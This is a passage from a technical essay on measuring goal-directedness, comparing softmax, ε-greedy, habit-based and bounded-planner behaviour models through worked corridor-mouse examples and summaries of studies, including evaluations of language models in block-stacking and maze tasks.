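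A simpler example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a mouse in a long corridor has cheese at both ends and four moves to choose from at each step. It walks twenty steps to the left, turns just before the cheese, and walks twenty steps to the right. Under either fixed goal, half of its forty steps are errors, so the fixed-goal agent mixture gives the path a negative log-likelihood of 51.3 nats, little better than the 55.5 for random guessing. A device that keeps going in the same direction predicts every step except the turn, and the device mixture gives 19.2. If the agent can switch goals, all forty steps are correct, and the figure is about 9.5. The fixed-goal assumption therefore makes a system that efficiently pursues two goals in turn look very incompetent at pursuing either.

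In the switching model, an agent at step t keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws a new one from the four. If the agent never needs to switch, allowing for switches lowers the log-likelihood by at most log(t + 1) nats. A switch lowers it by about log(t + 1) + log 4, which is 4.8 nats at step 30. Predicting one step correctly raises it by at most log 4 = 1.39 nats over random guessing, so a new goal adopted at step 30 has to predict at least four steps to make up for the switch. A system that switches rarely therefore still counts as an agent, unlike one that seems to want something new at every step. Baker and colleagues treat a simple heuristic based on low-level motion cues as the limiting case of their own model of changing goals.

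The switching technique comes from data compression. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) used it to improve programs that predict the next symbol from the preceding ones. These programs resemble the devices more than the agents, but Orseau and colleagues let only the agents switch. A device that could change its rule halfway might have done better than 64.49. Switching also did not combine well with the exact integral over ε, so they averaged over 50 evenly spaced values of ε.

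The reversal fits Rajcic and Søgaard's view that such results indicate only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would have little reason to object, since they call their probability subjective and say that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional, holds that the same system can in general be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and contrasts itself with work that assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. Still, the switching model predicts the trajectory 62 nats better than the fixed-goal model, which clearly favours switching once both models are considered.

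Real animals seem to change goals as well. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) modelled mice in a labyrinth as switching between two reward functions, labelled "exploring" and "tired". The mice are usually in the exploring state at the start of a trial, then tend to switch to the tired state, which leads them back to the entrance, and to stay in it until the end. The method predicted the movements of two groups of mice better than a rival method. MEG, like the fixed-goal agent mixture, tests one utility function for a whole run, so these mice would probably score low for either reward function alone.

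### How the two rules treat errors

Changing the goal model reversed a verdict, and changing the error model can also have large effects. Unlike the softmax rule, the ε-greedy rule treats stepping off a cliff and taking a slightly longer path as equal errors. The table shows each rule's best gain over random guessing for five pursuers, with β or ε fitted to the behaviour. The first two rows each cover a single decision. An error lowers utility by 0.1 in the first and by 5 in the second.

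| Pursuer | Gain with best β | Gain with best ε | Best ε | Total predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs 10% of the time in both decisions | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Errs 47.5% of the time when it costs 0.1, and 0.7% when it costs 5 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Satisficer: takes 0.8 from options worth 1, 0.8 and 0 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Myopic planner: takes 1 instead of going on to 3 or 0 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
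| Procrastinator: works on the last of nine days | 0.19 | 3.10 | 0.89 | 6.24 |

Each of the first two pursuers gets the maximum score under one rule and about half or less under the other. The ε-greedy rule therefore gives higher scores to pursuers whose errors do not depend on what is at stake. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* gives slips in movement and deliberate random choices made to gather information as two possible sources of such errors. The softmax rule gives higher scores to pursuers that take more care when more is at stake.

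A modeller who expects both kinds of error can combine the rules. In *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task*, the modelled subject picks one of four actions at random with probability ε and otherwise follows the softmax rule. Such a combination would fit both of the first two rows exactly, but it needs a second adjustable parameter.

In the last three rows, the ε-greedy rule does much better than the softmax rule, but only by fitting an error rate above chance. It describes the satisficer and the planner as agents that always avoid their best action, and the procrastinator as one that avoids it eight times out of nine. If the modeller capped ε at a random chooser's error rate, all three would gain 0. The satisficer gains 0.41 whether its preferred option is worth 0.8 or 0.99, because the rule counts anything less than the best as a full error.

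Orseau and colleagues integrate ε up to 1, which includes values at which the agent does worse than chance. Under the usual definition, an agent at ε = 1 chooses at random, but under theirs it never takes a best action. Like a negative β, this can make consistent failure count as evidence of pursuit. The effect depends on the number of actions. With two actions, avoiding the best one is as predictable as taking it, so ten failures in ten runs have the same likelihood, 1/11, as ten successes. With four actions, one of them best, a system that always takes the best gains up to 1.39 nats per step, while a system that never does gains only log 4 − log 3 = 0.29 if the modeller can't tell which of the other three it will take.

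Modelling an ε-greedy agent with the softmax rule does less harm when the modeller only wants to infer the goal. As long as the agent takes each best action more often than any inferior one, the softmax result of Skalse and Abate applies, and an algorithm will infer the right optimal policies. Its estimate of how bad the errors are will still be wrong, because an ε-greedy agent takes all inferior actions equally often, so the algorithm assigns them all the same value.

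### Habits as a rival to goals

The choice of rival matters most for systems with fixed habits. A habit that doesn't serve the tested goal gets a low MEG score, but the score doesn't explain the behaviour in another way. Comparing agents with devices can explain it, because a device can have the habit. Suppose each mouse below makes 100 runs in the corridor, with the cheese on each side 50 times. The cheese is the only candidate goal. A device sees which side the cheese is on and has its own action probabilities for each side. The table applies the formulas of Orseau and colleagues to these mice, in nats of negative log-likelihood. Random guessing scores 69.3.

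| Mouse | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 7.86 | 4.62 | 26 to 1 for agent |
| Goes to it 80% of the time on both sides | 53.97 | 52.35 | 5 to 1 for agent |
| Always correct on the right, 60% correct on the left | 39.35 | 52.35 | 440,000 to 1 for device |
| Always turns right | 7.86 | 71.40 | Overwhelming for device |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 7.86 | 4.62 | 26 to 1 for agent |

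The lopsided mouse is very probably a device, and the mouse that is 80% correct on both sides is probably an agent, although their MEG scores are the same. The device mixture can assign a different error rate to each side, while the agent mixture has a single ε. This counts against the agent hypothesis for any system that pursues a goal but makes errors at a rate that depends on the situation. Giving the agent a separate ε for each side would remove this disadvantage, but it would also make the two hypotheses identical in this corridor, so every mouse would come out at even odds.

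The classification of the mouse that always turns right agrees with common sense, but it depends on the list of goals. If the modeller adds "being on the right" as a second candidate goal, with the same weight as the cheese, the agent mixture's loss is only 5.31 and the odds are 13 to 1 in favour of classifying the mouse as an agent. Orseau and colleagues did not have this problem with the circling system, because none of their four goals rewarded circling.

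Even if the mouse always gets the cheese, 100 runs favor the agent hypothesis over the device hypothesis by only 26 to 1, although those runs provide 69.3 nats of evidence against random choice if ε is known to be 0. As with the thermostat, a simple rule, "turn left if the cheese is on the left, and right if it is on the right", describes the mouse nearly as well as the goal "get the cheese". A goal is a clearly better description only when the environment is too complicated for a short list of reactions, as the gridworld is for a device that cannot see where the balloons are.

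This advantage could disappear with a wider class of devices. If the modeller admits every computable device and gives shorter programs more weight, as in Solomonoff's theory, one of the devices is a program that takes a goal, works out the best actions and carries them out. Any agent can then be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the fixed length of the planning program, so a longer record can raise the evidence for an agent only up to a limit. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which penalises programs for running time as well as length. But this penalises devices for the time they spend planning and does not penalise agents for it, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving a goal whose description is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). Their experiments, with four goals and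 24 contexts, do not test whether this is the right correction.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares agents with yet another alternative, policies drawn uniformly from all possible policies. It generates the agents' policies by drawing reward functions at random and finding the best policy for each. Policies that are optimal for many reward functions come up more often this way than under uniform sampling. The agents are perfect optimisers, so the method needs no error rate. But even a single mistake then counts as part of the policy, and only a reward function that makes the mistake optimal can explain it. The paper also notes that a tiny change in a reward function can change the optimal policy considerably, which makes the measure hard to estimate.

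## Modelling the limits explicitly, and what that costs

The softmax and ε-greedy rules describe how often a pursuer errs but not why. A modeller who knows what limits a system, such as a short planning horizon or a habit, can build that limit into the behaviour model. Cognitive scientists and roboticists have built several such models, mostly to infer which of a few goals a person has. A measure of goal-directedness could use these models in place of the softmax rule and compare their predictions with a baseline, as MEG does.

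### Planners that search only so far

The myopic planner takes 1 now instead of moving on to a choice between 3 and 0. Tested against its real goal, it scores 0.028 nats per episode, with a negative β. The modeller can add a parameter for planning depth, the number of steps whose rewards the planner counts. At a depth of 1, taking the reward is worth 1 and moving on is worth 0, so the softmax rule with a large β predicts the first step almost with certainty. The score rises to 0.693 nats, the planner's total predictability, and β becomes positive.

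Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) make the general argument for such a parameter in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. Under the softmax rule, an action's probability depends on its true value and not on how hard that value is to work out. They describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star in a maze where the route is easy to find, but settles for the blue one in a maze where finding the route takes more searching, even though the best route is equally long in both. The softmax rule makes the same prediction for both mazes.

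In one model, an agent draws a search budget at each step and plans until the budget runs out. The modeller infers both the distribution of budgets and the agent's rewards. This takes less computation than it may seem, because many search algorithms can stop at any point and return the best answer so far. One run with the largest budget therefore also gives the answers for all the smaller ones.

Jacob and colleagues tested the model on five simulated agents, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, in a maze with five exits. It predicted 44% of the agents' moves in positions it had not seen, compared with 20% for a softmax model with a fitted β. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, whereas the fitted β did not differ significantly between the agents and so did not show how far each one looked ahead. The test favoured the budget model, because that model had generated the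 moves. The 20% is puzzling, since random guessing among four moves would be right about 25% of the time. Jacob and colleagues report that on human data, including chess moves, their model matched or outperformed softmax models, and that the inferred budgets correlated with players' skill.

A limited search can also explain failure. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a planner that examines a random number of states, carries out the partial plan it has found, and plans again. Its search favours states that seem close to the goal, with some randomness, but it executes its plans without error. One of their test problems is a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears, so a planner that looks too few steps ahead can use up the keys it needs to reach the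 gem it wants.

Eight people watched ten runs in this maze, six of them suboptimal or failed, and judged which gem the agent was after. The planner model's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a softmax baseline. In one run, the agent turned back to fetch a second key, which it needed for the blue gem. The people and the planner model switched to blue, while the softmax baseline still gave the yellow gem a high probability. The baseline assumes random action errors, which make it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own moves, so the return trip changed its inference little.

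A model can be wrong about how an agent plans and still be useful for inferring the agent's goal. Three quarters of the way through each run, the model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues picked the right gem in 73% of runs it had generated itself, 79% of runs by five human players, and 58% of runs by a softmax agent. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added two more sources of error to this planner. The planner can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, for example by stacking lettered blocks to spell "paer" instead of "pear", or carry out an action it did not intend. In one run, the agent spent a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and so could never open the second. Observers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened. The softmax model lowered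 the probability of red and raised that of yellow, the only gem still obtainable without keys. The same error occurs in MEG when a pursuer's mistakes lower its return below that of a random chooser.

Overall, the full model had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgements in the gem maze and 0.86 in the spelling task. Models with action noise alone did slightly better on maze runs whose only mistakes were unintended steps. In the spelling task, the softmax model also did well on short-sighted plans, which Alanqary and colleagues attribute to the agent having to undo only one or two actions. The softmax rule therefore seems adequate for brief, isolated mistakes, but fails when one early mistake determines much of what follows.

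### Errors that repeat

Someone who walks to work by a slightly longer route every day is making the same small mistake each time. Under the softmax rule, the first four days say nothing about the fifth once the modeller has fixed the goal and β. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, change this by applying the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single actions:

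p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. The person draws one policy from this distribution and keeps it. Each observed action makes the policies that favour it more probable, and so changes the forecast.

Suppose route A is worth 1 less than route B and β is 2. Each policy is a fixed probability of taking A, and all such probabilities have equal weight before the exponential factor is applied. The softmax rule gives A a probability of 12% every day, while the distribution over policies gives A a probability of 34% on the first day and 79% after A has been chosen four days in a row.

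Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, a softmax model that knew the game's objective predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The distribution over policies used the same objective and predicted them nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other players, although it had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person. Its advantage depends on people being fairly close to optimal, since it initially gives bad policies little weight. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge this and find that their players were close enough.

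A model that learns habits this quickly can predict a system well even when the goal contributes nothing. At β = 0, the goal drops out and only the learning remains, much as in the device model of *Agents and Devices*. Consider 100 runs in the corridor, 50 with the cheese on each side, and a uniform prior over action probabilities. For a mouse that always turns right, the model at β = 0 gains 61.5 of a possible 69.3 nats over random guessing, and no other β does better, so the goal adds nothing. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the gain is also 61.5 nats at β = 0, but it rises to 69.3 as β grows, so the goal adds 7.9. A score built on this model should therefore be the improvement over β = 0. If it were the improvement over random guessing, a habit unrelated to the cheese would score almost as highly as reliable pursuit.

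### Softmax around a habit

A simpler way to include a habit is to replace the uniform default in the softmax rule with another default policy, as in Ortega and Braun's formula. The log-odds of one action over another are then the log-ratio of their default probabilities plus β times the difference in their utilities.

The lopsided mouse is correct 99% of the time when the cheese is on the right and 60% when it is on the left, so its log-odds of turning right are 4.6 and −0.4 respectively. These figures fit a habit of turning right that contributes 2.1 in both cases and a pull of 2.5 towards the cheese. The habit alone would make the mouse turn right 89% of the time. When the modeller fitted the utility function instead, the 2.1 appeared as a preference for the right-hand side.

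The two descriptions fit equally well, but they predict different behaviour if the mouse deliberates more carefully. Suppose more careful deliberation doubles β. A liking for the right would double along with the pull towards the cheese, so with the cheese on the left the mouse would still turn right 31% of the time. A habit would stay at 2.1, so the mouse would turn right only 5% of the time.

The modeller can measure how much the goal adds to the prediction by comparing a model that includes both habit and goal with the best model that uses habit alone. For this mouse, habit alone gains 0.078 nats per run over the uniform baseline, and habit and goal together gain 0.329. The goal adds 0.251, which is more than the mouse's MEG score of 0.186. The mouse that always turns right gets 0, because its habit alone fully predicts its behaviour. The correction works only if the habit cannot depend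 on where the cheese is. Otherwise, the habit could reproduce any policy without a goal.

In Zhu and colleagues' model, where a person refuses large edits by default, the two terms can be told apart only when the edits vary in size. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the edits that reveal most about the difficulty of checking are ones the person will probably reject. Learning a pursuer's limits may therefore require observing it where it usually fails.

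### Measuring capabilities separately

All these models infer a limit from the behaviour that they are supposed to explain. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* takes the limit from separate tests instead. Its score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the agent's expected return, R₀ is that of a random policy, and R* is the best return possible with the agent's capabilities. The 80% mouse scores 0.6 if it could have found the cheese every time, and 1 if 80% is the best it can do.

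The researchers set the language models four tasks with three, four or five blocks:

- building the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights the model can learn only through noisy measurements
- dividing blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible, and naming the division
- building those two towers, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces the chosen one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia
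- doing the same when the heights are unknown.

For the first task, they estimated R* by simulation. They took the block heights from a real run, added to each an error sampled from the model's errors when it only had to measure a block, and picked the two blocks that then looked tallest. The true combined height of those two blocks was the return of an agent that made full use of the model's measuring skill. They ran each model 30 times on each task and subtask, and used 10,000 simulations for each setting.

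No model seemed to make full use of its capabilities on the two tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the researchers could not be certain they fell short. On the third task, no model performed perfectly, but these two still scored very highly for goal-directedness because they built towers as well within the larger task as they did separately. Their scores would have been lower if they had been based on return alone.

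The researchers also looked for other explanations of the low scores. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks in a single long conversation, and the models generally did better than when they did the whole task on their own, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its measuring skill allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model.

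This method corrects for any weakness that shows up in the subtasks, and it reuses the model's own errors instead of assuming a particular distribution for them. But the simulation draws each block's error without regard to which block it is, so it would treat a model that always overrated the first block on the list as one that errs at random. A model that did not use its full ability in the subtasks either would appear less capable than it is, and its score would be too high.

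The method misses limits that appear only when an agent has to combine steps. The myopic planner always picks the larger of two visible rewards, so it would pass a test of that skill. Its predicted return, R*, would be 3, but its actual return is 1 and a random chooser's, R₀, is 1.25. It therefore scores (1 − 1.25)/(3 − 1.25) = −0.14, as if it were working against its goal. Counting the short horizon as a limit on its capabilities doesn't help much, because R* then falls to 1, which is below R₀. The formula then gives the planner a score of 1, but would give a lower score to an agent that earned more.

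### Errors in a language model's moves

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares each move of GPT-OSS-20B with an optimal policy that treats equally good moves as equally likely. It does not use subtasks. The researchers tested five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid, for 3,000 runs in total. The share of optimal moves fell from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

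Some of the errors look random. The model sometimes made different moves from the same square, and its moves varied more as the grids became larger and denser. When the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed a grid, or swapped start and goal, they found no significant change in performance. This counts against a directional habit like the mouse's habit of always turning right.

Other errors were systematic. When the researchers placed a useless key on one of two equally short routes, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key. Since both routes are equally good, the attraction to the key hardly affects the optimality of individual moves, so a measure that scores only optimality would miss most of it.

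The model also erred more often when it was further from the goal, especially in the larger grids. This is hard to explain with a single β. A wrong step adds at most two moves to the route, one out and one back, wherever the model is. If each move's value depends only on the length of the remaining route, the softmax rule predicts roughly the same error rate near the goal and far from it, apart from differences in the number of good moves available. A limit on planning or perception fits the pattern better, since longer routes are harder to work out.

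The maps that the researchers reconstructed from the model's internal activations account for many of its suboptimal moves. Averaged across grid sizes, however, more of its moves overall were optimal on the real grid (86.9%) than on the reconstructed map (82.5%). This reversed when the researchers allowed for three, five or ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal. They take this as a sign that the model plans with an uncertain map. That may be right, but part of the improvement is automatic, because more moves count as optimal when there are more candidate positions.

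The evaluation doesn't show what share of the errors was random. Because the model ran ten times on each grid, one could estimate its action probabilities from the same records and then measure how well a softmax model fits them.

### Counting the policies that do as well

A modeller could avoid any assumptions about errors by measuring the share of randomly drawn policies that obtain at least as high a return as the system does. A smaller share is stronger evidence that the system's policy did not arise by chance. The negative logarithm of the share gives a measure in nats, the same unit as MEG.

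The result depends on how the modeller draws the policies. One option is to draw from the corridor's four deterministic policies, each of which assigns a turn to each position of the cheese. Another is to draw a probability of going to the cheese for each side, uniformly from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores of four mice under both methods.

| Mouse | Share of deterministic policies that do as well | Score (nats) | Share of policies with random probabilities that do as well | Score (nats) |
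|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 25% | 1.39 | 0% | ∞ |
| Goes to it 80% of the time | 25% | 1.39 | 8% | 2.53 |
| Always turns right | 75% | 0.29 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Confuses left and right | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

If the distribution over policies includes only deterministic ones, the 80% mouse scores as highly as the perfect one, because no deterministic policy has a return between theirs. If the distribution instead draws action probabilities at random, the perfect mouse's score is infinite. The measure has no β to fit, but the choice of distribution plays much of β's role.

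Like MEG, the measure uses only the return, so it gives the same score to the mouse that always turns right and one that tosses a coin. The myopic planner scores 0.29 with deterministic policies, since three quarters of those policies have a return of at least 1. Dropping the error model therefore doesn't help with biased pursuers, whose errors count against the goal unless the analysis accounts for them.

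### What each freedom costs

Modelling the errors explicitly adds parameters, and each one lets the model fit more systems. This drawback is partly statistical, and the modeller can calculate that part.

Suppose the modeller doesn't know how far the myopic planner looks ahead and considers ten depths, each with a weight of one tenth. The average prediction of the ten models gives the record at least a tenth of the probability that the best one gives it, so not knowing the depth lowers the log-likelihood by at most log 10 = 2.3 nats, however long the record is. The right depth gains 0.693 − 0.028 = 0.665 nats per episode over the full-depth model, so after four episodes the gain exceeds this maximum loss.

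That calculation still lets the modeller choose β without penalty. If the modeller instead averages over β, giving every rate of taking the nearer reward the same weight, the model needs seven episodes to outperform random guessing. Each additional parameter typically lowers the log of the averaged likelihood by about half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, or 2.3 nats for 100 observations.

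The penalty for extra parameters can be small even for very flexible models. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function of the state, so that a person can be more reliable in some situations than in others. In the most extreme version, a grid with 100 squares would have 100 separate values of β. If the agent visited each square 100 times, the penalty would be about 230 nats, while the maximum possible gain with four moves per square is nearly 14,000. But as the earlier discussion of β showed, a free β in every situation can make the score the same for many different goals, and a longer record does not fix this.

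The depth parameter has the same problem in the planner's corridor. A system that takes the reward of 1 fits a depth of 1, and one that moves on and takes the reward of 3 fits any greater depth. A machine that always pulls the nearest lever would therefore score 0.693 as a short-sighted pursuer of reward. After four episodes, the gain in fit would outweigh the penalty for the extra parameter, and more episodes of the same kind would strengthen the wrong conclusion that the machine pursues reward.

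Testing a system on varied problems guards against accidental fits. If it faces twenty different problems with two options each, it can respond consistently in about a million ways. Ten planning depths can perfectly match at most ten of these with a positive β and ten more with a negative β, so the lever-pulling machine is unlikely to match any depth by accident. If the modeller instead allows every kind of planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies, and every reward function can be paired with some planner that fits the behaviour.

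Comparisons between behaviour models also have to allow for differences in flexibility. Alanqary and colleagues chose the best of 24 parameter settings for their full model in the gem maze and of 48 in the spelling task, compared with six values of β for the softmax model. To check whether this explained the full model's advantage, they compared the models across all their settings, and the full model kept its lead at nearly all of them.

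### What to report with a score

Rajcic and Søgaard hold that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. If so, the score should come with a description of the model, and a few more numbers would help a reader judge the score.

The description should cover the behaviour model, including the available actions, any default policy and the planning horizon, and should state which parts the modeller fixed before seeing the behaviour. The modeller should report the fitted β with its sign and the units of utility, and report the misfit alongside the score. The modeller should also repeat the calculation with a second behaviour model that includes the most plausible bias, penalising that model for any extra parameters and adding any habit it contains to the baseline.

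The table does this for five familiar pursuers. Utilities for the mice are +1 and −1, and all figures except β are in nats per run. The figures for the second model assume a record long enough to make the penalty for its parameters negligible.

| Pursuer | MEG | β | Misfit | Second model | Score under the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that is 80% correct on both sides | 0.193 | 0.69 | 0 | Softmax around a habit | 0.193 |
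| Mouse that is 99% correct on the right, 60% on the left | 0.186 | 0.68 | 0.143 | Softmax around a habit | 0.251 |
| Mouse that always turns right | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | Softmax around a habit | 0 |
| Myopic planner | 0.028 | −0.23 | 0.665 | Planning depth of 1 | 0.693 |
| Mouse that confuses left and right | 0.693 | −∞ | 0 | Softmax around a habit | 0.693 |

The first two mice have almost the same MEG score and β, but the misfit shows that the second mouse's errors follow a pattern. The planner's large misfit and negative β are warnings, and the second model shows that a short horizon would explain both. The mouse that always turns right still scores 0, but its regularity now has an explanation.

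The best-fitting β for the mouse that confuses left and right is negative under both models, and its sign is the only warning of the confusion. Adding a parameter for crossed signals would make the best-fitting β positive, but could not rule out that the mouse dislikes cheese.
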